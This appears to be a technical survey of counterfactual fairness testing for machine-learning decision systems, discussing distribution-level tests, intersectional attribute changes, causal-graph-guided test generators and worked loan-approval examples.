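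The same idea would work for counterfactual situation testing. The tester could replace the bank's decisions with those of a rule that uses only the applicants' background factors, then count how many women the program still flags. Such a rule is counterfactually fair if the equations are right, so if the program still flags 250 women, the 288 flags for the real bank would be very weak evidence of discrimination.

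### Comparing whole distributions

Neighbours become less useful as the number of features grows, because even the nearest may differ from the complainant in many ways. A tester can avoid searching for neighbours by comparing the model's outputs for everyone at once.

A tester can sometimes detect discrimination without a second record. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) shows that if the Berkeley graph has no hidden causes, counterfactual fairness implies equal admission rates for men and women. Under that assumption, a clear difference in rates rules out counterfactual fairness, so the university's rates of 44 per cent for men and 35 per cent for women would be enough to fail the full test.

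*Testing for Causal Fairness* describes a more general test called CF-CLOT, designed for data with many features, such as images. It runs the model on every record before and after changing the sensitive attribute, then measures how far apart the two collections of outputs are. The distance comes from Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*. It relies on a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two outputs are, from 0 up to a maximum $K$. Let $s_{PP}$ be the average similarity between two outputs for the original records, $s_{QQ}$ the average between two outputs for the changed records, and $s_{PQ}$ the average between an output of each kind. The distance is

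$$D = \frac{s_{PP} + s_{QQ} - 2s_{PQ}}{4K - s_{PP} - s_{QQ}}$$

If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and $D$ is zero; $D$ never exceeds 1. The test assumes that $D$ is at most some tolerance $\epsilon$, and rejects this assumption only if the measured distance exceeds $\epsilon$ by more than sampling error would explain. Zhou and colleagues stress that failing to reject means the distributions are within tolerance, not that they are identical. The test can also fail to reject because the sample is too small.

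CF-CLOT suggests three levels of strictness: a tolerance of zero for very sensitive matters such as racial bias, up to 0.1 for gender bias, and above 0.1 for age bias. Ranking the attributes this way is a policy decision that statistics cannot support.

A tolerance on $D$ is also much more lenient than it looks. Suppose the decisions are yes or no, and the kernel is the simplest one, which is 1 if two decisions match and 0 if they don't. If the bank approves 35 per cent of women as they are and 44 per cent of their changed versions, the three averages are 0.545, 0.507 and 0.518, and $D$ is only about 0.006. For $D$ to reach 0.1, the approval rates would have to be about 31 and 69 per cent. A tester who reads a tolerance of 0.1 as ten percentage points would therefore pass a model with a gap of almost 38 points. It helps to work out what a tolerance means for approval rates before adopting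 it.

As with approval rates, opposite effects can cancel out. If changing the attribute turns ten rejections into approvals and ten approvals into rejections, $D$ is zero.

The experiments on CF-CLOT give only limited support for its test. On three public datasets about students and obesity, models trained without the attributes that the test rejected at tolerances of 0 and 0.1 behaved much like models trained without any sensitive attributes. At 0.3, the test accepted most of these attributes as fair. The choice of tolerance therefore affects the result, but the experiments don't show which setting is right. The image experiment used 29,672 photographs of faces and treated the emotions disgust, fear, sadness and anger as sensitive attributes. These are the categories that the model was meant to recognize, so the result provides little evidence about discrimination by sex or race. On student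 and credit data, removing the attributes that CF-CLOT rejected gave slightly worse results than a method that uses a causal graph.

In this form, CF-CLOT is an attribute-only test. The distance can be computed between any two sets of outputs, though, so a tester with a causal model could instead use the outputs for full counterfactual records. The theory assumes two independent samples, but a person's actual and counterfactual outputs are closely linked. A cautious tester would therefore take the actual outputs from one half of the people and the counterfactual outputs from the other half.

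## Changing several sensitive attributes together

The rejected loan applicant has a race and an age as well as a sex, and a bank may treat her worse because of the combination. The definitions of fairness already cover such combinations. Kusner and colleagues let $A$ stand for a set of attributes and require the same prediction for every value the set can take. The model must therefore give her the same prediction whether the tester changes her sex, her race, or both. The attribute-only criterion, as Chen and colleagues describe it, also lets the tester change one attribute or several.

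Counterfactuals are harder to compute when several sensitive attributes change together. Each person has many more alternative versions, and the effect of changing two attributes may differ from the sum of their separate effects. One sensitive attribute may also influence another, and the data may contain very few people with a particular combination of attributes.

### How many versions a person has

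Suppose a bank records sex with two values, ethnicity with five and age group with four. There are 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 profiles, so each applicant has 39 alternatives to the actual one:

| Attributes changed | Alternative profiles |
|---|---|
| One | 8 |
| Two | 19 |
| All three | 12 |

Changing one attribute at a time covers only eight of the 39 possible changes. Covering all 39 for 1,000 applicants takes 39,000 counterfactual records, or 39 million if each counterfactual is a distribution that the tester represents with 1,000 samples.

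Changing several attributes together can produce profiles that clash with the rest of the record. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) describes a test generator that tries every combination of protected attributes, and acknowledges that some of the resulting people are unrealistic. The generator uses rules of thumb to limit the problem, such as not letting a married woman have "husband" in the relationship field. These rules catch contradictions, but they don't estimate how changing the attributes would have affected the person's job or income.

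If each change to an attribute shifts the model's score by a fixed amount, whatever the other attributes are, the tester can measure the eight single changes and add their effects to get the effects of the 31 combined changes. This doesn't work when the attributes interact.

### Effects that do not add up

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced *intersectionality*, the idea that several forms of oppression can combine into a distinct experience of discrimination. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) distinguishes an additive model, in which the disadvantages add up, from an interactive model, in which the combination has an effect beyond their sum. A structural equation can express this extra effect with a term that multiplies two attributes.

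In an invented example, $G$ is 1 for a woman, $R$ is 1 for a non-white person, and $X$ is salary in thousands:

$$X = 50 - 4G - 6R - 5GR + U$$

The last coefficient lowers earnings by an extra 5 for non-white women only. Suppose a non-white woman earns 40. The equation predicts 35 for her group, so her background term $U$ is 5. A lender approves anyone who earns at least 53.

| Change | Salary | Gain | Decision |
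|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | – | reject |
| Sex only | 49 | 9 | reject |
| Race only | 51 | 11 | reject |
| Both | 55 | 15 | approve |

Both single-attribute tests pass, and only the joint change reveals the failure. The gains from the two single changes add up to 20, but the joint gain is 15, because either change alone removes the extra loss of 5 and adding the two gains counts it twice.

A failure that appears only in the joint test does not prove that the attributes interact. Suppose the equation were $X = 50 - 6G - 8R + U$, with no interaction. A non-white woman who earns 40 would earn 46 as a non-white man, 48 as a white woman and 54 as a white man. Again only the joint change gets her past 53, because neither effect is large enough on its own. To detect an interaction, the tester must compare the joint gain with the sum of the single gains, and yes-or-no decisions don't show the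 size of each gain.

The joint test also cannot replace the single-attribute tests, because the effects of different attributes can offset each other. Suppose being a woman lowers someone's salary by 10 and belonging to another group raises it by 8. A woman in that group who earns 48 would earn 58 as a man. If both attributes were changed, she would earn 50, and the lender would still reject her.

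The interaction may also be inside the model under test. For example, a decision tree might penalize only applicants who are both female and non-white. A joint attribute-only test can detect this penalty, but it can't detect the failure in the salary example, because the lender there uses only salary.

All these figures assume that the woman's $U$ would still be 5 in every profile, which no experiment can check. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) gives an example with two groups in which the data leave one correlation undetermined, between what a person's feature would be in one group and what it would be in the other. With 40 profiles there are 780 such correlations, one for each pair.

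Comparing approval rates one attribute at a time can also hide unfairness. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025) gives an example in which 79 per cent of people have a certain outcome for every value of either of two attributes, so the unfairness is visible only when both are considered together. It warns that developers could make a system look fair by choosing which attributes to report. It also argues that checking combinations in an opaque system requires accounting for the causal relations among the features, which research on individual fairness commonly assumes away.

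### A causal model with interactions

Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2020), in *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, put interactions into the structural equations. They predict each feature from its parents with

$$\sum_k b_k V_k + \sum_i c_i A_i + \sum_{i<j} d_{ij} A_i A_j$$

where the $V_k$ are the ordinary parents, the $A_i$ are the sensitive attributes, and $b$, $c$ and $d$ are coefficients. The last sum has a term for each pair of sensitive attributes, like the −5 in the salary equation. The model stops at pairs. For sex, ethnicity and age group, a complete equation would need 39 coefficients, one for each alternative profile, and stopping at pairs leaves out 12 of them.

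Yang and her co-authors use the model to correct rankings. They compute the score that each candidate would have as a member of one chosen group, then sort by those scores. A tester can use the same calculation. Let $X$ be a mediator and $Y$ the score, and let $\epsilon^X$ and $\epsilon^Y$ be the person's background terms. For a new sex $g'$ and race $r'$, the counterfactual is

$$x' = f_X(g', r') + \epsilon^X, \qquad y' = f_Y(x', g', r') + \epsilon^Y$$

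If the mediator is resolving, meaning the tester accepts it as a fair basis for the decision, the recorded $x$ replaces $x'$.

Yang and colleagues also allow a mediator to be resolving for one attribute but not for another. A natural way to compute this is to keep the accepted attribute at its actual value in the mediator's equation. Suppose the lender may rely on pay differences between the sexes but not on those between races. The applicant's salary is then 51, as in the race-only test. If the lender may instead rely on race differences but not sex differences, it is 49. Both calculations add back the whole interaction of 5, so they treat it as part of the effect the tester rejects. If the interaction is instead treated as part of the accepted effect, the first calculation adds back only the plain race effect of 6, which gives 46. Labelling salary "resolving for sex" is consistent with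 either 51 or 46.

Their invented moving company shows how much the choice can matter. The company ranks applicants by a score that gives lifting ability a weight of 0.8 and applies a direct penalty of 0.08 to Black applicants. In one version of the data, Black applicants' lifting ability is 0.1 higher, perhaps because of previous experience. This raises their scores by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which cancels the penalty. A full counterfactual test for race would therefore find no effect, while a test that holds lifting ability fixed would find the entire penalty.

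Yang and colleagues also found signs of an interaction between race and gender in real data. They ranked 4,162 defendants from the COMPAS court records by risk score, giving those with the lowest scores priority for release. A higher share of white men than white women ranked near the top of the list, while a lower share of Black men than Black women did.

When they corrected this ranking and treated prior arrests as non-resolving, the first 500 places all went to Black defendants. This is probably an artefact of the scores, which are whole numbers from 1 to 10. Adding even half a point to white defendants' scores puts every white defendant who scored 1 behind every Black defendant who also scored 1. A test that compares such corrected scores with a cut-off could report many failures for the same reason.

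### When one sensitive attribute influences another

In that model, nothing causes the sensitive attributes. That assumption is usually reasonable for sex and race, but not for every attribute commonly treated as sensitive. Zuo and colleagues mention that where people come from can affect their religion. Age also affects marital status, and many people would object to a lender that penalized applicants for either.

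In another invented example, let $A$ be 1 for an applicant under 30 and $M$ be 1 for one who is single:

$$X = 50 - 8A - 4M + U$$

Suppose 80 per cent of people under 30 and 40 per cent of older people are single. If marital status depends on one background factor with two cut-offs, as home ownership did, half of the single people under 30 would also be single if they were older. An applicant under 30 is single and earns 40, so $U$ is 2. The lender now approves anyone who earns at least 50.

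| What the tester sets | Marital status | Salary | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age to 30 or over | single or married, 50% each | 48 or 52 | reject or approve |
| Marital status to married | married | 44 | reject |
| Age to 30 or over, marital status to single | single | 48 | reject |
| Age to 30 or over, marital status to married | married | 52 | approve |

In the top row, the tester intervenes only on age, and marital status responds to the change. In the third row, the tester fixes marital status at its value in the original record, which cuts the arrow from age to marital status. Changing one sensitive attribute while copying a second from the original record is therefore an intervention on both.

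A program that loops over every combination of age and marital status produces the last three rows but not the top one. Omitting that row does no harm if the model passes for every combination, because changing age alone must leave the applicant in one of them. But if the model fails for only one combination, the tester still needs the arrow from age to marital status to work out how likely that combination is.

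Kusner and colleagues would count the causes of a sensitive attribute, such as the mother's race, as sensitive too. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) treats this rule as a requirement of counterfactual fairness and notes that most published causal graphs assume it. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) objects that the rule is very demanding because it requires measuring every ancestor of every protected attribute. It cites China's one-child policy, which mainly affected urban areas and shifted the sex ratio towards boys. Birthplace could then count as a cause of a child's sex, and a tester who followed the rule would have to treat birthplace as sensitive. Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, holds that the rule was never fundamental to it and that deciding what to protect is a value judgement.

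Two sensitive attributes can also be correlated in the data when neither causes the other. In the court records that Yang and colleagues used, women make up about 19 per cent of the white defendants and 14 per cent of the Black defendants. Race does not affect sex, so the difference must come from who gets arrested and recorded. A causal discovery algorithm might still draw an arrow between race and sex, and the tester should forbid that arrow.

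### Attributes of a neighbourhood

Some sensitive attributes describe a person's surroundings. Mhasawade and Chunara give the example of an algorithm that allocates health services to people it predicts will smoke. A neighbourhood's socioeconomic status affects the resources available there, residents' health, and the racial discrimination that residents experience, so in Mhasawade and Chunara's model it is a cause of a personal sensitive attribute. They call a decision fair if it would be the same in a world where the person was advantaged in both the neighbourhood attribute and the personal one.

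Neighbourhood attributes can be included only if they are not computed from the residents' own data. Average income is excluded because each resident's income helps determine it. If average income also affected residents' incomes, the causal graph would contain a loop.

In ten simulated datasets of 2,000 people each, correcting a model for the personal attribute alone left an average gap of 0.7 to 0.9 between actual and counterfactual predictions. Correcting for both the personal and neighbourhood attributes brought the gap close to zero and lowered accuracy from 94.5 to 91.5 per cent. The data came from the same equations as the correction, so the result confirms the arithmetic and shows what a tester misses by leaving out the neighbourhood attribute.

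A further result is harder to explain. When they corrected for both attributes but left out the arrow between them, the gap stayed large. Yet once a tester sets both attributes, the arrow between them has no influence on the second record. Their own formula for the joint effect through a mediator is

$$w(e_P + e_I)$$

where $e_P$ and $e_I$ are the direct effects of the neighbourhood and personal attributes on the mediator, and $w$ is the mediator's effect on the outcome. The strength of the arrow does not appear in it. Some other difference between the two versions may be responsible.

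On the Adult census records, Mhasawade and Chunara treated nationality as the higher-level attribute, since it can affect education and marital status. They estimated an unfair effect of 3.716 for sex alone and 10.65 when they included the unfair paths from nationality. Correcting for the larger effect lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Nationality is a weak proxy for a neighbourhood, and they acknowledge that other datasets may suit the method better.

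### Too few people to estimate the effects

Combining attributes divides the data into small groups. If half of a bank's applicants are women, 5 per cent belong to a certain ethnic group and 10 per cent to a certain age group, and the three attributes are unrelated, then 1,000 records contain only two or three women in both groups. In the court records, about 6 per cent of defendants, or about 250 people, are white women.

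The interaction is the hardest effect to estimate because it depends on the smallest group. Suppose background terms have a standard deviation of 10 and the data contain ten non-white women. The 95 per cent margin of error for their average salary is then about ±6.2, which is larger than the interaction of 5 that the tester wants to measure. The verdict on the applicant who earns 40 depends on the interaction, since she would earn at least 53 as a white man only if it is at least 3.

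Leaving out the interaction makes the estimates look more stable, but here it favours the lender. When the data contain very few non-white women, an additive equation gets its coefficients almost entirely from the other three groups, which gives losses of about 4 for sex and 6 for race. The equation then predicts that the applicant would earn 50 as a white man, so the lender would still reject her and the test passes. The rarer the group, the less its data affect the coefficients. It is safer to keep the interaction, run the test at both ends of the interaction's plausible range, and report whether the verdict changes.

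### Multiple and intersectional discrimination in law school admissions

Alvarez and Ruggieri tested for two kinds of discrimination against non-white women. For *multiple discrimination*, they ran the test for race and the test for sex separately, and counted the women whom both tests flagged. For *intersectional discrimination*, they merged race and sex into one attribute, which is 1 for a non-white woman and 0 for everyone else, and ran a single test. They report that European Union law recognizes only multiple discrimination, and that legal scholars fear the law overlooks intersectional cases.

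The data are the 21,790 law school records with the invented admissions rule. Non-white women make up 8.4 per cent of the applicants. Each comparison uses 15 neighbours per group, and the numbers in brackets are statistically significant cases. For multiple discrimination, both tests had to be significant at the 2.5 per cent level, half the usual 5 per cent.

| Method | Multiple | Intersectional |
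|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situation testing | 5 (0) | 14 (14) |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 8 (4) | 130 (130) |
| Plain counterfactual check | 5 (0) | 113 (113) |

All eight cases of multiple discrimination are also among the 130. Alvarez and Ruggieri conclude that testing for multiple discrimination fails to account for intersectional discrimination. They had expected multiple discrimination to be an upper limit on intersectional discrimination.

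Much of the gap follows from the definitions. A case counts as multiple discrimination only if both the race test and the sex test are positive. The sex test flagged only 78 women of any race, so there could be at most 78 such cases. Intersectional discrimination needs only one positive test, on the merged attribute. If race lowered grades and sex had no effect, the two-test rule would find almost nothing, while the merged test could find many cases even though combining sex with race added nothing to the effect of race.

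The results closely resemble that situation. For the 122 women whom only the merged test flagged, the sex test found average rejection rates of 96 per cent in the control groups and 94 per cent in the test groups. The race test found 93 and 23 per cent, and the merged test 93 and 1 per cent. Alvarez and Ruggieri describe race as the dominant attribute. They add that, for this reason, lawyers advise complainants to rely on the dominant attribute and not to claim multiple discrimination.

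The merged test may be mostly a race test. It flagged 7.1 per cent of non-white women, and the ordinary race test flagged 7.3 per cent of non-white applicants of both sexes. For the plain check, the shares were 6.2 and 6.6 per cent. The experiment therefore shows that requiring two separate findings leaves out many women who have evidence of discrimination, but not how many of them would have no claim under either attribute alone. Recognizing intersectional discrimination would matter most for those without such a claim.

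The counterfactual is also ambiguous, because setting the merged attribute to 0 means "not a non-white woman", which fits white men, white women and non-white men. In these data, those groups make up about 53, 39 and 8 per cent of the comparison population, so about 92 per cent of it is white. An equation with only the merged attribute shifts the applicant's values by the average difference between non-white women and this mixed group.

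In the salary example, the same mixture would change the woman's salary from 40 to about 52.95. This is below the lender's cut-off of 53, so the test passes, even though she would earn 55 as a white man and get the loan. The 52.95 is an average over three profiles and matches none of them. If the bank attracted more white men, the average would rise above the cut-off without any change in the woman, the lender or the causes of pay. A tester can avoid this by testing each of the three profiles separately.

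### Failures in language models that need two changes

Counting failures that no single change reveals is a more direct way to find out whether joint tests are worth their cost. Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025), in *HINTER*, did this for language models that classify text. Their generator, HInter, works on pairs of attributes chosen from race, gender and body:

1. It searches a text for a word linked to each of the two attributes, using a dictionary of 444 words taken from annotated social media posts.
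2. It writes three new versions, one with the first word replaced, one with the second replaced and one with both replaced.
3. It compares the grammatical structure of each version with the original and discards those that differ too much.
4. It runs the model on the remaining versions and compares the outputs with the output for the original.

A failure is *hidden* if the model's output changes when both attributes are replaced together but not when either is replaced alone. For example, GPT-3.5 classified one film review as negative, and still did so when HInter changed only "British" to "Pakistani" or only "people" to "trans women". When HInter made both changes, GPT-3.5 classified the review as positive.

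Souani and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and several versions of BERT, on film reviews and four kinds of legal text. The output changed for 14.61 per cent of the double replacements, and 16.62 per cent of these failures, or about 2.4 per cent of all double replacements, were hidden. These are old models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the comparison between single and double changes is still informative.

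The paper reports that single-attribute testing misses five times as many failing inputs as two-attribute testing does, 57,160 against 11,705. The gap arises because there are far more ways to change two words than one, so two-attribute testing has many more inputs. The proportions missed are almost the same, since about 17.0 per cent of the double failures have no matching single failure and 16.6 per cent of the single failures have no matching double failure. Each kind of test misses about a sixth of what the other finds, so it is worth running both when resources allow.

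A hidden failure doesn't show that the model has a special bias against the combination, because two small shifts may together move a text across a decision boundary that neither would cross alone, as in the additive salary equation. The output may also change for reasons unrelated to bias. On a task with 100 possible labels for European legislation, the outputs of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 changed for about 90 per cent of the double replacements, which suggests that almost any edit would alter them. Replacing pairs of neutral words would give a baseline, but none of the experiments includes one.

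Some replacements also alter what the text is about. In another review, HInter changed a description of a film from "cute" to "manly" and counted this as a change of body. The grammar check cannot catch such cases, since both words are adjectives. It removed 129 million of the 132 million versions that HInter generated, and was the slowest step. Generating the tests on a large computing cluster took 3 days for the shorter texts and 21 for the longer ones. Souani and colleagues stopped at two attributes because of the computation needed to go further, so they would have missed failures that need three changes at once.

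## Searching for the inputs that fail

A tester who can compute counterfactuals still has to choose which records to start from. Alvarez and Ruggieri start from people already on file, computing a counterfactual for each recorded complainant. This suits a court judging a past decision, but a bank about to release a model also needs to know how it would treat people who have not applied yet.

Testing on recorded people gives only limited assurance about future applicants. If a bank tests 1,000 past applicants and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, there would be about 300 failures among the next 100,000 applicants from the same population. If the bank starts lending in a new region, the bound no longer holds.

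The opposite extreme is to test every possible record. Du and Chen count the possibilities for eight datasets, including these five:

| Dataset | Recorded people | Possible records |
|---|---|---|
| Law school | 20,708 | 9.20 × 10<sup>6</sup> |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 1.45 × 10<sup>8</sup> |
| Adult | 45,222 | 4.81 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
| German credit | 1,000 | 8.85 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
| KDD (census records) | 284,556 | 4.13 × 10<sup>15</sup> |

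At a million records a second, a tester could try every possible law school record in about nine seconds, but trying every possible KDD record would take 131 years. Exhaustive testing is therefore realistic only for small records, and even then most of the combinations match no real person. For larger records, a generator has to search for the inputs that fail.

### How CausalFT guides a search

Most generators treat all the non-sensitive features alike. Du and Chen noticed that a model's response to the sensitive attribute often depends heavily on one other feature. In a neural network trained on Adult, the effect of age on the prediction varied a lot with marital status but hardly at all with education. On the German credit data, a different feature interacted with age. Their tool, CausalFT, uses a causal graph to pick such a feature and then wraps around an existing generator, which takes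 50 to 100 lines of code. It works as follows:

1. *Learn a graph.* The program runs LiNGAM on the 70 per cent of records that also train the model. It keeps the other 30 per cent as starting points for the search.
2. *Pick the linked feature.* It follows every path in the graph from the sensitive attribute to the outcome, collects the features that come directly after the attribute, and keeps the one with the highest score.
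3. *Form a loose pair.* It takes a starting record and creates a partner that may differ in the sensitive attribute, the linked feature or both.
4. *Search.* The existing generator changes the other features in both records, looking for a pair with different decisions. It leaves the sensitive attribute and the linked feature alone.
5. *Repair.* If the two records in a failing pair differ in the linked feature, the program looks for a new partner for each. The partner must be a recorded person who differs only in the sensitive attribute and gets a different decision. If there is none, the program discards the record.

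The score in step 2 compares the effects of two interventions. For sensitive attribute $s$, candidate feature $r$ and outcome $y$, it is

$$c(s, r) = \frac{\theta}{n^2}\sum_{\alpha}\sum_{\beta}\left|P(y \mid do(s = \alpha)) - P(y \mid do(r = \beta))\right|$$

where $do$ marks an intervention, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ run over the possible values, $n^2$ scales the sum, and $\theta$ is the strength of the arrow from $s$ to $r$ in the fitted graph. The program computes the score on 100 random records, repeats this 20 times and takes the median. For race in the law school data, the entrance exam score comes first with 4.75, and the next feature gets 2.29.

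This is a rule of thumb and does not measure how much race changes the exam score. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so if the sum is scaled to an average, a score of 4.75 must come mostly from $\theta$. But $\theta$ depends on the units of the feature. Unless the program rescales the features first, a feature measured in many small units, such as exam points, tends to score higher than one measured in a few large units.

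Du and Chen give an example from the Adult dataset with gender as the sensitive attribute. The search found a separated man and a married woman who matched in everything else and got different predictions. This pair doesn't count as a failure, because marital status differs too. The program then found a record of a married man who matched the woman in everything but gender and got a different prediction from hers. Du and Chen report that no other method had found this failure.

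The repaired pair is an ordinary attribute-only test. The causal graph helped find it, but the pair contains no estimate of how the woman's record would have looked if she had been a man. Like any attribute-only generator, CausalFT cannot find failures in a model that does not use the sensitive attribute.

The repair rule, as described, also conflicts with the reported counts. Du and Chen require one record in every counted pair to come from the held-out data, which helps to keep the tests realistic. But if two records differ only in gender and one is a recorded person, the other is that person with the gender switched. A tester could find every such pair without a search, by switching the gender of each held-out person. For COMPAS, the held-out 30 per cent is about 1,850 people, so there can be at most 1,850 such pairs. Yet for one neural network, Du and Chen count about 3,070 pairs on average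 even without CausalFT, so either the counts or the rule must differ from the description.

### What the experiments show

Du and Chen ran six generators, including ADF and NeuronFair, with and without CausalFT. They tested logistic regression, a random forest and two neural networks on eight datasets. With two or three sensitive attributes per dataset and three metrics, this gave 1,296 comparisons. Each run produced 10,000 different records, and they repeated each run ten times.

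CausalFT significantly improved the results in 1,209 comparisons, 93 per cent of the total. On Dutch census data with gender as the sensitive attribute, it raised the number of discriminatory inputs that NeuronFair found from 3,020 to 3,440. On the Adult dataset, also for gender, it raised the share of discriminatory inputs from 27.2 to 28.4 per cent with ADF but lowered it from 30.8 to 30.1 per cent with another generator, EIDIG.

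Only one of the three metrics counts discriminatory inputs. The other two measure gaps between groups in the generated records, so two-thirds of the 1,296 comparisons rely on gaps between groups of mostly invented people. A wider gap may reflect where the generator searched rather than how the model treats real applicants. One of these two metrics also requires each person's true outcome, which an invented person does not have.

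To test whether causality matters, Du and Chen replaced CausalFT's choice of linked feature with one based on correlation, taken from a training method called FairRF. CausalFT did significantly better in 831 of 1,296 comparisons, or 64 per cent. This understates its advantage, because both methods picked the same feature for six of the 18 combinations of dataset and attribute, so 432 comparisons could only be ties. CausalFT did significantly better in 96 per cent of the remaining 864.

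But the advantage may come from a smaller search space rather than from causality. Du and Chen note that FairRF often picks features with many possible values, and fixing such a feature leaves the generator fewer inputs to search. A comparison with a randomly chosen feature that has a similar number of values would show how much the causal graph contributes.

The procedure improves on an attribute-only generator and adds little running time. Learning the graph and choosing the feature took 8 to 78 seconds, and the whole procedure added at most about 270 seconds to a run.

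### Generators that change dependent features

A generator can instead change the dependent features within the test pair. This requires a rule for each dependency, and *Fairness Invariants* gets its rules from two sources.

One small program creates an artificial population of job applicants. It represents ethnicity as a number, and if that number is above 10, it adds 5 to the rank of the applicant's college, where a lower rank is better. A separate hiring function accepts anyone whose college rank is 5 or less, or whose years of experience minus college rank is more than −5.

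The function hires an applicant with 12 years of experience, a college ranked 15 and an ethnicity value below 10, because experience minus college rank is −3. If their ethnicity value were above 10, their college would rank 20 and the difference would be −8, so the function would reject them. A test that changes only ethnicity can't find this failure because the function never uses ethnicity. When the test also updated college rank, the decision changed for 2,250 of 30,000 applicants.

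Nearly all of these failures lie in a band where the college rank before any penalty exceeds the years of experience by 0 to 5. Random sampling found plenty of them because about one applicant in 13 fails. If the penalty were 0.05 instead of 5, the band would be a hundredth as wide, and random sampling would need far more applicants to find as many.

*Fairness Invariants* trains a decision tree to describe where the failures are. In this example, the tree produced 97 rules, which together cover 98 per cent of the failures. The paper uses such rules to withhold automatic decisions from people in the affected regions, but a generator could also use them to choose where to sample next.

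The other rules keep each record consistent. When the test changes a person's sex, for example, it also changes "husband" to "wife". Real data do not come with the program that generated them, so the approach has no causal rules for the data where a bank would need them most. For 20 neural networks trained on real records, the researchers took failing pairs from Themis, LIMI and ExpGA, which change only the sensitive attribute.

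Many fields in tax software depend on one another. *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and Trivedi, 2024) describes Tenforty, a tool that tests an open-source tax program by comparing similar taxpayers. One check requires that a couple with a blind spouse get at least as large a tax benefit as an otherwise identical couple. The oracle is an inequality because the law deliberately treats the two couples differently. Tenforty repeatedly changes the most promising inputs to make the violation as large as possible. It generated an average of more than 36,000 test cases for each of four yearly versions of the program and found failures in two of those versions.

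Tenforty has no causal model. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues suggest, as future work, learning a causal graph of tax fields from experimental data and US Census data, then using it to compute both taxpayers in a pair as counterfactuals. Part of the graph might be easier to get than they suggest, because tax law defines many of the dependencies. For example, a deduction for medical expenses depends on whether the expenses exceed 7.5 per cent of adjusted gross income. Data would be needed only for dependencies that the law doesn't define, such as how a disability affects earnings.

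For the check on blind spouses, the tester should still hold income fixed, because the rule compares couples with the same income. A causal graph would be more useful for inventing plausible households and for studying how the tax system affects disabled people overall.

### Searching around a person and their counterfactuals

In *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces* (2024), Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues proposed a way to vary a person's record while preserving its causal links. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, chosen to change the model's output. Ehyaei and colleagues perturb the person's background factors and use the structural equations to update the features.

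They assume a known causal model with additive noise, so subtraction recovers the background factors. A person is then a list containing the sensitive attribute and one background factor for every other feature. The rejected loan applicant becomes

$$(A, U_1, U_2) = (1, 5, -1.5)$$

Setting $A$ to 0 and running the equations forward gives her usual counterfactual, with a salary of 65 and savings of 23. If the search raises $U_1$ from 5 to 6, she would have a salary of 56 and savings of 18.3 as a woman, and a salary of 66 and savings of 23.3 as a man. Savings change along with salary in both records. A generator such as ADF could raise her salary by one and leave her savings unchanged, or even lower them.

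Ehyaei and colleagues measure the distance $d$ between two people using this list and count a difference in the sensitive attribute as zero. The applicant and her male counterfactual are therefore at distance zero. The search region around a person $v$ is

$$B_\Delta(v) = \{w : d(v, w) \le \Delta\}$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest distance allowed. For a small $\Delta$, this region consists of a small neighbourhood around the person and another around each of their counterfactuals. When $\Delta$ is zero, it contains only the person and the counterfactuals themselves.

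They use these regions to train models and not to generate tests. Training penalizes a model for errors on a person's counterfactuals and for outputs that change sharply when continuous features change slightly. The table shows the share of people for whom some record in the region gets a different decision, averaged over 100 runs:

| Dataset | Training | Counterfactuals only | Neighbourhoods too (Δ = 0.05) |
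|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Adult | Causal adversarial | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| COMPAS | Causal adversarial | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Accuracy fell slightly. Training against ordinary perturbations, which ignore the causal model, left the counterfactual figure for Adult at 0.18. The improvement depends on the causal model being correct, because the same model generated the counterfactuals for both training and measurement.

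The larger regions in this method contain people of the same sex as the original person, so a decision can change within a region for reasons unrelated to sex. For example, a bank might reject a woman who scores 107.9 and approve another woman who scores 108. A test generator would need to use the region only to find new people, then compare each new person with that person's own counterfactual.

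Ehyaei and colleagues also work out where failures lie when the equations and the classifier are both linear. The failures form a band along the decision boundary, and its width depends on the total effect of the sensitive attribute on the model's score. In the loan example, the band for women runs from 88 up to 108. A search that moves toward the boundary will therefore find any failures quickly.

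### A search loop for counterfactual tests

Put together, these methods suggest how a fully counterfactual generator could work:

1. Choose a valid starting record.
2. Infer the person's background factors.
3. Change the sensitive attribute and recompute its descendants.
4. Run the model on both records and apply the oracle.
5. If the pair passes, change the background factors to move it towards the decision boundary, rebuild both records and return to step 4.

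In the loan example, suppose the starting record is a woman with a salary of 50 and savings of 17. Her score is 84, and her background factors are $U_1 = 0$ and $U_2 = -1$. As a man, she would have a salary of 60, savings of 22 and a score of 104. The cut-off is 108, so the bank rejects both versions and the pair passes. In terms of the background factors, the two scores are

$$\text{woman: } 86 + 1.6U_1 + 2U_2 \qquad \text{man: } 106 + 1.6U_1 + 2U_2$$

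Raising $U_2$ by 2 adds 4 points to each score. The new woman has savings of 19 and a score of 88, and her male version has savings of 24 and a score of 108. The bank rejects her and approves him, so the search has found a failure.

The coefficient of 1.6 shows why the generator needs the equations as well as the model's gradient. The bank's score counts each unit of salary once and each unit of savings twice. An extra unit of $U_1$ raises salary by 1 and savings by 0.3, so it adds $1 + 2 \times 0.3 = 1.6$ to the score. A generator that used only the bank's formula would leave out the effect through savings and compute a coefficient of 1.

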